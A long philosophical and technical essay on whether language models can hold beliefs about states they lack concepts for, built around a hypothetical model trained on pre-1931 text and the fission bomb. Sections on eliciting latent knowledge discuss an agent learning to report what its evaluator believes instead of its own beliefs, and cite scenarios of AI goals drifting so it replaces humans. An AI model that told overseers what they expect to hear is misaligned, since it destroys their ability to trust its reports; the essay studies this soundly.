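A system's expressive power is the range of things it could ever express. A system is Turing-universal if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Some very simple systems are Turing-universal, such as Rule 110, which consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for changing their colours. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are Turing-universal, partly because people can learn such systems and reason about them. If concepts are computations, as they assume, then people can already express every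 possible concept in principle, and learning cannot add expressive power.

Rule and Piantadosi claim that a mind can build, run and analyse any computation as part of its own thinking, which they say is more than following rules mechanically. People can master a few simple universal systems, but that does not establish this claim. A clerk who followed rules to change the colours of squares by hand would not begin to think about carburettors when the pattern happened to encode that concept.

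Real minds also have limited memory, so the thoughts they can form depend on the concepts they have already built. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't form a thought that needs six unless it first combines some of them into a chunk and gives that chunk its own symbol.

The fission bomb makes a good worked example, with invented numbers. Suppose a mind has 1,024 basic symbols, so picking out one of them takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If each symbol always takes the same number of arguments, a description with n symbols needs 10n bits in total, which is its description length.

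| Stage | Description of the bomb | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic symbols only | POWERED-BY(BOMB, CAUSE(SPLIT(NUCLEUS), SPLIT(NUCLEUS))) | 7 | 70 bits |
| After naming SPLIT(NUCLEUS) "FISSION" | POWERED-BY(BOMB, CAUSE(FISSION, FISSION)) | 5 | 50 bits |
| After naming the whole description | FISSION-BOMB | 1 | 10 bits |

Adding two names to the list barely changes the number of bits per symbol. Storing the definition of FISSION takes 20 bits, but the second description is 20 bits shorter than the first every time the mind uses it. With a limit of five symbols, the mind can form the second description but not the first, so one useful name lets it express in practice a world-state that it could previously express only in principle.

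The length of a description also shows how unlikely the mind is to come up with the idea unprompted. If it picked symbols at random, it would produce the first description about once in 10²¹ attempts, the second about once in 10¹⁵ and the third about once in a thousand. But a longer description doesn't mean the state itself is less likely. "A fission bomb did not destroy the city" needs an extra symbol for "not", yet someone in 1930 who understood it should have been almost certain it was true.

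To measure possession, Rule and Piantadosi compare two quantities. T(c) is the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) is the information that a learner has to get from outside in order to represent it. Then

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if somebody types all of it, so R is about as large as T and the program possesses almost none of the text. A program that displays the whole book at the press of one button possesses nearly all of it.

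Another program might have an unlabelled button for each of the book's nineteen chapters. The user has to supply their order, which takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits, and the program possesses about 91% of the text. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, but they used a natural logarithm here instead of base 2.) All these programs have the same expressive power, since a user can type any text into any of them.

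Possession can even be negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that because we are used to thinking about space and time in Newton's way, R may be larger than T for relativity, meaning that teaching the concept takes more information than specifying it.

By this measure, the 1930 model might possess much of the concept of a fission bomb. Because its training data included Wells on "atomic bombs", it would need less help to connect atoms with bombs. One difficulty is that T depends on the choice of basic symbols. In the worked example, a mind with FISSION among its basic symbols would need 50 bits instead of 70. Mathematicians can prove that changing the language changes T by at most a constant, but for a single concept the constant may be larger than T. The measure also doesn't determine how much of a concept a mind must possess before it can have a credence about it.

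### New concepts that are not combinations

Combining old concepts may not be the only way to get a new one. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* rejects an assumption behind Fodor's argument, that the content of a new representation must follow from the contents of older ones. Shea's main example is NETtalk, a network that researchers trained in the 1980s to turn English spelling into sounds. Before training, activity in its middle layer correlated with many features of the text, as almost any activity would, but did not represent them. After training, the patterns of activity fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the network used this division to work out the sounds. The training procedure produced the division by strengthening whatever correlations helped, without anyone defining a vowel for the network in terms of strings of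 letters.

Margolis and Laurence give a similar account of how someone could learn a primitive concept. A person who sees zebras for the first time records their stripes, shape and movement under a new mental symbol, and assumes that zebras share some hidden nature. A painted horse might trigger the symbol, but the person would stop believing it was a zebra on learning that it was a horse. The person learns the concept without using a definition of a zebra. Rule and Piantadosi would add that even a primitive concept has parts, just as a letter on a computer consists of bits, though these parts are not themselves concepts.

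These accounts answer Fodor well, but they help less with the 1930 model. NETtalk formed its groups because training on examples that contained vowels changed its weights. Text from before 1931 contains no reports of fission, and a prompt doesn't change the weights. Shea's account therefore explains where the model's basic concepts might have come from, but the model still has to combine them to form the concept of a fission bomb during questioning.

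### Believing something you have never considered

Even if the model could assemble a proposition about a fission bomb, it might never have done so before someone asked. Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active now, from dispositional ones, which are inactive but can become active. Your belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional while you are asleep. Chalmers places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activity and its dispositional ones in its weights. He adds that there may be infinitely many dispositional attitudes, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q.

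Some philosophers go further and hold that believing is just having the right dispositions. On this view, you believe p if you would agree with it when asked, be surprised to find it false, and rely on it in your plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know nothing about the inside of his head. Representationalists reply that he believes this only if he has an internal representation with that content. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs according to all viable theories based on behavioural dispositions or on how well an observer can interpret a system's behaviour.

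In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani argues that people can have dispositional attitudes to propositions they are unaware of. She supports this with the example of two people who have never considered that Bob's flat might have another tenant. A first-time visitor, to whom the flat looks like communal housing, would be only mildly surprised to learn of one, but a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. She leaves open whether the attitude behind this difference should be called "credence".

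Suppose the 1930 model gives sensible answers about fission bombs once someone explains the term. Whether it already had the belief or got it from the explanation depends on what the explanation added.

If someone asks a model, "Did a bomb that works by splitting the nuclei of atoms destroy this city?", every word is familiar to the model and the question provides no evidence about what destroyed the city. A confident "no" must therefore draw on what the model learned in training. If a person's instant "no" to the question about elephants and bowling expresses something they already believed, the model's "no" seems to do the same. The case is similar if the questioner first defines "fission bomb" as a bomb of this kind. The definition gives the model a new word, but its doubts about such a bomb still come from what it learned about bombs and atoms in training.

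A page of physics, by contrast, can provide evidence as well as vocabulary. For example, the model might read that splitting uranium nuclei releases energy and neutrons, and that the neutrons split more nuclei. If it then becomes confident that a bomb based on this reaction could destroy a city, most of that confidence comes from the page.

There has to be some limit on how much help is allowed. The psychologist Susan Carey similarly argued that if the potential to acquire a concept counted as possessing it, everyone would possess every concept at birth, and the claim would be empty. A student who would accept a theorem after a year of lectures does not believe it now. A reasonable standard requires the model to answer without new evidence, keep its answer when someone rewords the question, and use it elsewhere. The last requirement fits the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's account,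 in which believing that it is raining typically involves treating this as true in any reasoning where it matters.

### What a finite network can build

The case for combining known concepts is weakest when it moves from what a system could build to what a particular network does build. Language models are transformers, networks whose layers use attention, and each has a fixed number of layers of a fixed width. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results limit a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps to a class of problems called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using a number of components that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Many natural problems probably lie outside this class.

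Proofs that transformers are Turing-universal rely on idealisations. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that a well-known 2021 proof requires numbers of unlimited precision, and that transformers with fixed precision are not universal. The models that paper examines store each number in 16 bits. *Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that universality results for looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, assume parameters of unlimited size, and that limiting the size introduces an extra error.

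A model can do much more if it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, a method called chain of thought. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that, with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can simulate any circuit with T components. So a model that can't form a complicated description in one pass may still be able to work it out in writing.

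Depth is probably not the obstacle for the fission bomb, because its description, the longest in the table, has only four levels: a bomb powered by a process in which one event causes another, where each event is the splitting of a nucleus. The theoretical limits concern tasks in which the number of successive steps grows with the input. An example is working out which of five cups hides a coin after a hundred swaps, where each swap acts on the result of the one before. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) suggests that such long chains have to be computed step by step, though it calls the general claim an open conjecture. Fixed depth is therefore a stronger objection when a state takes a long derivation to specify than when it takes a short phrase.

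Experiments can test whether a network joins the parts of a short phrase. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained separate probes to find names and countries in a model's activity, and another to find which name went with which country. Together, the probes let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". A name and a country that belonged together had matching values in one part of the model's activity. This is direct evidence that language models combine concepts into propositions, although the researchers chose the types of concept in advance and all of them were familiar.

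Other evidence suggests that the combinations can be fragile. Chalmers also discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But critics found that such edits often work in only one direction. For example, when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An artificial edit may be more fragile than something learned in normal training, but a model could still handle "a bomb that splits nuclei" well and fail when someone asks about the same state from a different direction.

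A model that does form the proposition also needs a sensible probability for it, which the probabilities of the parts do not determine. Suppose the model gives credence 0.2 to "a bomb destroyed the city" and 0.01 to "nuclei split in the city that day". The laws of probability allow any credence from 0 to 0.01 in both being true, and they do not settle whether the splitting powered the bomb. To set these credences, the model needs information about how the parts interact.

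Fodor's *pet fish* example shows that this knowledge does not come automatically. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. Fodor used the example to argue that concepts cannot be prototypes, meaning summaries of typical features, but it also shows how a network that merely blended such features could go wrong. The 1930 model might blend typical bombs with typical atoms and expect a bigger ordinary explosion, and the survivors' illness weeks later would be evidence against that. A model that reasoned from radioactivity could do better, because newspapers in the late 1920s had reported on factory workers who fell ill after painting watch dials with radium.

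## The view that the problem is translation between two sets of concepts

In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley isolated a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston and that this air could absorb a lot of it. The word "oxygen" appears nowhere in his notes from that year because it was coined later, but he had many beliefs about oxygen, which he described with other concepts. Phlogiston, by contrast, does not exist, and no single concept in modern chemistry corresponds to it.

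On the third view, a language model may often be in Priestley's position with oxygen. When researchers conclude that a model cannot express a state of the world, they may only have failed to find a mapping from its concepts to ours. A probe finds only what people train it to look for, and many of the autoencoder units in Claude 3 Sonnet had no obvious meaning. Some may be noise, but others may stand for concepts that people have no words for. The 1930 model might have a single state for energy released from inside atoms, which writers of the time discussed in connection with radium and the Sun. That state might cover fission without matching our concept of it, and a probe for "fission" could miss it.

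### Carrying a goal from one model of the world to another

The problem of translating between ontologies came up early in research on artificial agents, where it concerned goals. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) points out that even an agent whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips needs a model of the world that includes paperclips. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer make sense. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

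De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and look up its value there. He works with simple models in which the agent takes an action, the world moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. A matrix T gives the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a matrix A gives the probability of each signal in each state. Let φ be the map from the new model to the old one, and ψ the map back. Both can spread one state over several. With the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, a good pair of maps should make

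ψ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ for every action, and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, you should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same signals. De Blanc imposes the same conditions in the other direction. He measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprisal from predicting with the approximate probabilities instead of the correct ones. A search program looks for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

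He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search was this:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
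| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translation preserves the agent's goal, since only the new right end maps to the old right end. The same mapping can translate credences. If the agent gives each of the five cells a credence of 0.2, the translated credences are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

De Blanc remarks that mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. In his figures, this holds for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle. After a round trip, cell 3 comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28, and more often as one of its neighbours. The old model has no state for the exact middle, so the translation cannot preserve a belief that the position is cell 3.

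De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was too early to look for algorithms while so many philosophical problems remained open. Another asked why he had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value changes if you swap the two models being compared.

A commenter in another online discussion in 2011 questioned whether such crises would happen at all. If an agent's goal and its prior, meaning its initial credences about how the world might be, are both defined in one ontology, no observation can take the agent outside it. The agent will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, explain the new observations within the old ontology. For example, an agent that believes only in classical particles could suppose that a vast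 classical computer simulating quantum physics produces everything it sees.

The agent's goal would still be well defined, but it might no longer be about the things its designers meant. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* describes an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If this agent came to believe that its world was a simulation running on a vast computer, it might count the carbon atoms in the computer and ignore the simulated ones, which we would call real.

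The 1930 model resembles this agent in one way, because its weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt. Given a description of a fission bomb, it might represent a huge quantity of radium that releases all its energy at once. It would then predict a flash, great heat and later illness, even though the mechanism is wrong. Whether we should translate this state as "a fission bomb" depends on what we want to know. The translation is good enough for working out whether survivors will fall ill, but not for working out whether uranium would work as well as radium.

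### Two ways to answer one question

Researchers who study how to question AI systems face the same problem, and they also worry that a system may learn to tell people what they expect to hear. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the task "eliciting latent knowledge", where latent facts are those hidden from the person asking. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the task as designing a way to train a capable system that honestly reports its beliefs.

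The version with mismatched concepts starts from two models of the world. The human model has a set of states S, a prior P over them, and a rule for what one would observe in each state. The machine has its own states S′, prior P′ and rule. Both receive the same observations ω, such as news reports or video. Questions are in human language, so their answers depend on S. There are then two ways to answer a question q:

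Direct: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

Indirect: Answer(q, P(s | ω))

In the direct method, the machine works out its credences over its own states, and a map c from S′ to S translates them. In the indirect method, the machine works out what a human would conclude from the observations. If the question is about the future, the machine first uses its own model to predict what people will see.

Suppose the person in 1930, with credences of 0.3 in earthquake, 0.5 in fire and 0.2 in bombardment, hears the reports of a flash and delayed illness and asks a modern machine, "Was the city bombed?" The machine's hypotheses also include a fourth cause, a fission bomb. The likelihoods for the first three causes come from the earlier catch-all example, and the other figures are also invented.

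| Cause | Machine's prior | Likelihood of the reports | Machine's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0.30 | 0.001 | 4% |
| Fire | 0.50 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Ordinary bombardment | 0.19 | 0.005 | 13% |
| Fission bomb | 0.01 | 0.5 | 69% |

The map c has to send the fission bomb somewhere in the person's model, and bombardment is the closest match, so the direct answer is 13% + 69% = 82%. The indirect answer is 43%, which is what the person would arrive at with only the three familiar causes. The direct answer is better, but the person does not learn from it that this was an unusual kind of bomb.

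The methods differ most when the observations are misleading. If an enemy destroys the city and broadcasts an old newsreel of busy streets, a machine that knows about the trick would answer that the city is gone if it used the direct method, but that the city is fine if it used the indirect method, because viewers would conclude that. Training may still favour the indirect method because it needs only the two models of the world, whereas the direct method also needs the map c, which could be very complicated.

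In the reverse case, modern people ask the 1930 model, "Did a fission bomb destroy the city?" The human model has a state for "fission bomb", but the machine's model may not. If none of the machine's states maps to it, the direct method gives a probability of 0 whatever the reports contain. This 0 comes from a gap in the map, so it does not express certainty that the answer is no.

One could patch the gap by assigning 1% of the machine's credence in "bombardment" to "fission bomb". If its credence in bombardment is 43%, its translated credence in a fission bomb is 0.43%. Whoever built the map chose the 1%, so evidence of radiation could raise the machine's credence in bombardment as a whole, but not the share that goes to fission.

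The indirect method still produces a confident answer. A modern reader who learns of a flash and delayed illness may well infer a nuclear bomb, but that credence is the reader's. We could mistakenly attribute such an inference to a real model. If the 1930 model wrote a story about a flash and a mysterious illness, we might say that it had described a fission bomb, even though we had supplied the concept.

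The translation view therefore applies only if the model contains something to translate, whether a single feature or a combination of features. If nothing in the 1930 model corresponds to fission, just as nothing in modern chemistry corresponds to phlogiston, no search for a mapping will succeed.

### Why labelled examples do not settle the translation

Even if a model's concepts can be translated into human ones, people may not be able to find the right translation by choosing one that fits the answers they already know. Suppose a model can be in 20 different states and people can label 12 of them "yes" or "no". A translation that gets all 12 right could still label the other eight in any of 2⁸ = 256 ways, and those eight may be the cases where people need the model's help.

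A flexible enough map can also reproduce almost any set of answers. Suppose a layer's activity is a list of 4,000 numbers, and we record it for 500 sentences. If none of these lists is a weighted sum of the others, some linear probe will reproduce any labels we give the sentences, even random ones. A probe could therefore appear to detect the concept of fission in a model that had no trace of it.

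Testing the probe on new sentences would expose the coin tosses, but it can't resolve every ambiguity. In a version of de Blanc's corridor where the agent drifts left or right at random and can see only whether it is at an end, swapping left and right leaves every probability the same. A mirror-image map therefore scores exactly as well as the correct one, and more data of this kind can't separate them.

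Researchers can narrow the choice by requiring a map to respect changes as well as states. If f′ is a change to the machine's state and f is the corresponding change in human terms, then

c(f′(s′)) = f(c(s′))

Changing the state and then translating should give the same result as translating and then making the change. The edits to the Othello model's activity were a check of this sort, and they provide much stronger evidence than matching labels. But such a check requires knowing which internal change corresponds to, say, "make the bomb larger", which is already part of the translation.

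Friedl and colleagues show that the difficulty has sources besides mismatched concepts. They use causal influence diagrams, which represent facts, decisions and rewards as points connected by arrows. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. In their main example, an agent reads temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather. Its developers have no direct measurement of sunshine, so they can't base its reward on whether the sun shone.

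They distinguish the real structure of the environment from the agent's own model of it. A truthful answer about a fact Y gives its real value. An honest answer gives the value y that is most probable in the agent's model, meaning that

P_agent(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_agent(Y = y* | what the agent observes)

for every other value y*. A sufficiently capable and well-informed agent will be honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

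Friedl and colleagues then prove two results about an evaluator who rewards answers according to the evaluator's own best guess at the truth. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, the agent earns the most reward by copying those mistakes. Every fully capable agent will therefore report what the evaluator believes.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the honest agent and the agent that copies the evaluator give the same answers throughout training. For example, an engineer might label every training example of code correctly but miss subtle bugs in code written to deceive. A training method that treats equally capable agents alike may then produce either agent. The theorem doesn't show that the bad outcome is likely, and it doesn't cover methods that use evidence from inside the agent.

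Both results assume that people and the agent share the same variables, so ontology mismatch is a further problem. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. Under their definition, the question has no answer, because P_agent(Y = y) is undefined for such a variable. The honest reply for the 1930 model seems to be "I have no such concept", but their set-up allows only values of Y as answers. For such variables, the view that there is no credence without a concept replaces the translation view.

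### Concepts that models have and people lack

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines each have some concepts the other lacks. They suggest that the Go program AlphaGo may have used a concept that people lack in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, when its 37th move in the second game surprised experts.

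The best evidence for this view comes from chess. Schut and colleagues searched the program AlphaZero for concepts that went beyond human knowledge, then taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had held a world title. As the translation view would predict, the grandmasters could learn concepts that people had no name for. Their skill helped, and an ordinary player might have been unable to follow the lesson.

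Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should invent new words for machine concepts instead of stretching old ones. For instance, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would remind researchers that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from ours. A short name is also easier to combine with other words.

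An opponent could say that existing words are enough, since one can always write a longer description. The paper concedes that this may be possible for any concept, but replies that long descriptions get in the way of communication. That concession makes its title too strong. If a long enough English description exists, the machine's concept can be expressed in existing words, though it takes many of them, as describing a fission bomb did before anyone used the word "fission".

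Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary, starting with the embedding of an unrelated word, and trained only that embedding. The 2,100 training examples paired requests for "a [new word] answer" with answers of a certain kind, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence ones. They then asked the model what the word meant and put its explanation into a fresh prompt in place of the word. A good explanation should cause the same behaviour.

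The table shows how much of the difference between the model's normal answers and the training examples each method reproduced. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
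| Average of all seven kinds | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long explanations worked nearly as well as the words, although a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. They failed badly for the habit of using the word "like", which suggests that a model can learn a pattern without being able to describe it.

In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is a small but clear case of ontology mismatch, because an English word affected two models in a way that no English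 speaker would expect.

Most of the concepts in these experiments came from people, so the experiments mainly show that a model can describe a human concept it has learned under an unfamiliar name. The concept least like a human one was "more probable according to a Gemini model". With the new word, the model gave such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. So a model can sometimes use a concept that a handful of examples does not convey. Hewitt's summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, says that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can explain what they have learned.

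A model can also mishandle a new human word even when it already has a concept for what the word means. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved the average quality of machine translation.

Another approach is to translate a model's activity into ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder has one network that describes a pattern of activity in words and another that tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, by asking it for a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay author's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings tested, Qwen answered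 more accurately from descriptions of its activity than from the text. Its activity evidently contained information that it did not use when asked directly.

This supports the claim that a model can encode more than it reports, although people already have words for age, period and native language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the rebuilt patterns captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals in three Claude models. The paper also cautions that a description can score well without being true, because the score compares patterns of numbers. The missing 20 to 40% may include concepts that English can't easily express, but it may also be noise or a shortcoming of the two networks.

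### Whether different learners reach the same concepts

The translation is harder the more a machine's concepts differ from ours. According to the natural-abstraction hypothesis, they should often be similar, because the structure of the world makes some ways of summarising it more useful than others. For example, to predict where a thrown ball will land, you need its position and velocity but not the position of every atom in it. Any learner with limited memory that has to make such predictions would benefit from treating the ball as a single object.

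Chess programs provide some evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers have found internal activity in them that corresponds to familiar human ideas, such as the safety of the king. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it had no human games to copy. But it also had concepts that were new to grandmasters, so the hypothesis can be true of some concepts in a system and false of others.

Critics expect the concepts of AI systems to become more alien, and the differences to matter more, as the systems become more powerful. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what might follow if the hypothesis is false. An AI could aim to keep "humans" around but mean something so different by the word that it would replace us with things we would not call human.

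Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim likewise reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. They point out that tiny, apparently meaningless changes to a prompt can still greatly change a model's answer, and that a machine with superhuman abilities will probably have ideas we haven't had. Their argument is persuasive in areas where machines outperform people, but it gives little reason to expect models to have alien concepts of bombs or cities.

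A more moderate position is that convergence depends on the kind of concept. A machine that predicts the physical world may well have something close to our concept of an electron. Its concepts for possible actions may differ more, and its concepts for its own workings may differ most. An idea such as "easy to understand" depends on how much effort thinking takes for a human, and a machine may have nothing comparable. If this is right, fission should be among the easier concepts to translate, at least for a model that has it.

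The 1930 model may not have the concept of fission, and the natural-abstraction hypothesis does not predict that it should. Learners converge on a concept when it helps them predict their data, and no text from before 1931 reports fission. Two models with different designs, both trained on the same pre-1931 text, might well share concepts of bombs and radium but lack a concept of fission.

The natural-abstraction hypothesis also affects how much we can conclude from a failed search. If machine concepts are usually close to ours, a good probe should find any concept of fission the 1930 model has, so finding nothing would be fairly strong evidence that the concept is missing. The same result would be much weaker evidence if machine concepts are often alien. The claim that we have merely failed to find the right mapping is therefore most believable where the hypothesis is false.

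## Whether probabilities over text are beliefs about states of the world

The 1930 model gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, including "a fission bomb destroyed the city." People who think a credence requires a concept will say this is only a probability of text. Those who think a model can have a credence by combining words into a proposition can treat the probability as a sign of one, as long as the model does combine them. On the translation view, any credence is in the network's internal activity, and the output is one of its effects. The disagreement depends partly on what a network's last layer can express and partly on what the earlier layers track.

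### What the output layer can express

Let h be the last token's final list of numbers and D its length, or width. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of D weights, w. To get a token's score, the program multiplies the matching entries of w and h and adds up the results, which gives w · h. Some models also add a fixed number, called a bias. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

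P(token i | text) = e^(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ · h)

Every term is positive, which is why no token ever gets a probability of exactly 0.

The logarithms of the correct probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible text so far and a column for every token. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. A model without biases produces a table of scores with a rank of at most D, because each row is a weighted sum of the same D lists. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. If the correct table has a rank above D + 1, no choice of weights can reproduce it. This limit is the softmax bottleneck, which Yang and colleagues described in 2018. It applies to real models because vocabularies are usually much larger than D.

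In the smallest example, h is a single number x, and three tokens have weights of −1, 0 and 1 with no bias. Their scores are −x, 0 and x, so the middle token has a probability of

1 / (e⁻ˣ + 1 + eˣ)

The sum e⁻ˣ + eˣ is never less than 2, so the middle token's probability never exceeds 1/3. The three tokens are equally likely at x = 0, and one of the outer tokens is the most likely at any other value, so the middle token is never more likely than both of the others, whatever the text.

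With more dimensions, a token can likewise never be ranked first if its weights lie inside the shape formed by the other tokens' weights, like a point inside a triangle. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 published models for such tokens. A fast algorithm looked for an h that would rank each token first, and a slower, exact algorithm checked the tokens for which the fast one found none. Only 13 models had such tokens, which were mostly rare fragments. All 13 were translation models, and none of the seven language models had any.

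Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely one and give it the right probability. For example, suppose the tokens' weight vectors are arranged around a circle. Pointing the hidden state h at one of them gives that token the highest score, and making h longer raises the token's probability from an equal share towards 1.

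The bottleneck matters even less for a yes-or-no question. The method that Hofweber and colleagues propose divides the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". If we ignore other ways of answering, the result is

credence = 1 / (1 + e^−((w_yes − w_no) · h))

If "yes" and "no" have different weights, then for every value between 0 and 1, some h produces it. The last layer therefore does not prevent the 1930 model from outputting any particular credence about fission.

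Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does more harm during training. Feedback about tens of thousands of token probabilities must pass back through the narrow last layer before it can adjust the rest of the network. In five model families, this step removed 95 to 99% of the feedback, as measured by the size of the gradient (the list of suggested adjustments). They also trained eight 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in the width of the last layer. The widest needed 700 million training tokens to match what the narrowest achieved with about 11 billion.

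The clearest example is an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this pattern perfectly for a vocabulary of any size, but with 131,072 symbols, training failed at every learning rate tested. A gradient can lose most of its size without losing most of its useful information, and large models do learn to repeat words. Still, the example shows that a network can fail to learn a pattern it has ample capacity to express.

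### Belief states over hidden causes

To predict text well, a network may need to track the process that produced it. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure which state the process is in but can have a credence in each. A belief state is the set of these credences.

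Imagine a newspaper that prints one word a day. In wartime it prints "alarm" with probability 0.8 and "quiet" with probability 0.2, and in peacetime the other way round. Each night the country stays at war or at peace with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. A reader who gives each state a credence of 0.5 sees "alarm". The probability of this word appearing and the country being at war the next day is

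0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37

The corresponding figure for peace is 0.13. Dividing both by their total, 0.5, gives new credences of 0.74 and 0.26. The general rule is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where η is the row of old credences and x is the new token. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The column of ones, **1**, simply adds up the results. The table continues the example.

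| Words so far | Credence in war | Credence in peace | Probability that the next word is "alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| alarm | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| alarm, alarm | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| alarm, alarm, quiet | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from such processes without showing them the hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. A belief about the three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the beliefs of a perfect predictor of Mess3 form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's activity, a list of 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. A map fitted to a fifth of the data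 also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the fractal disappeared.

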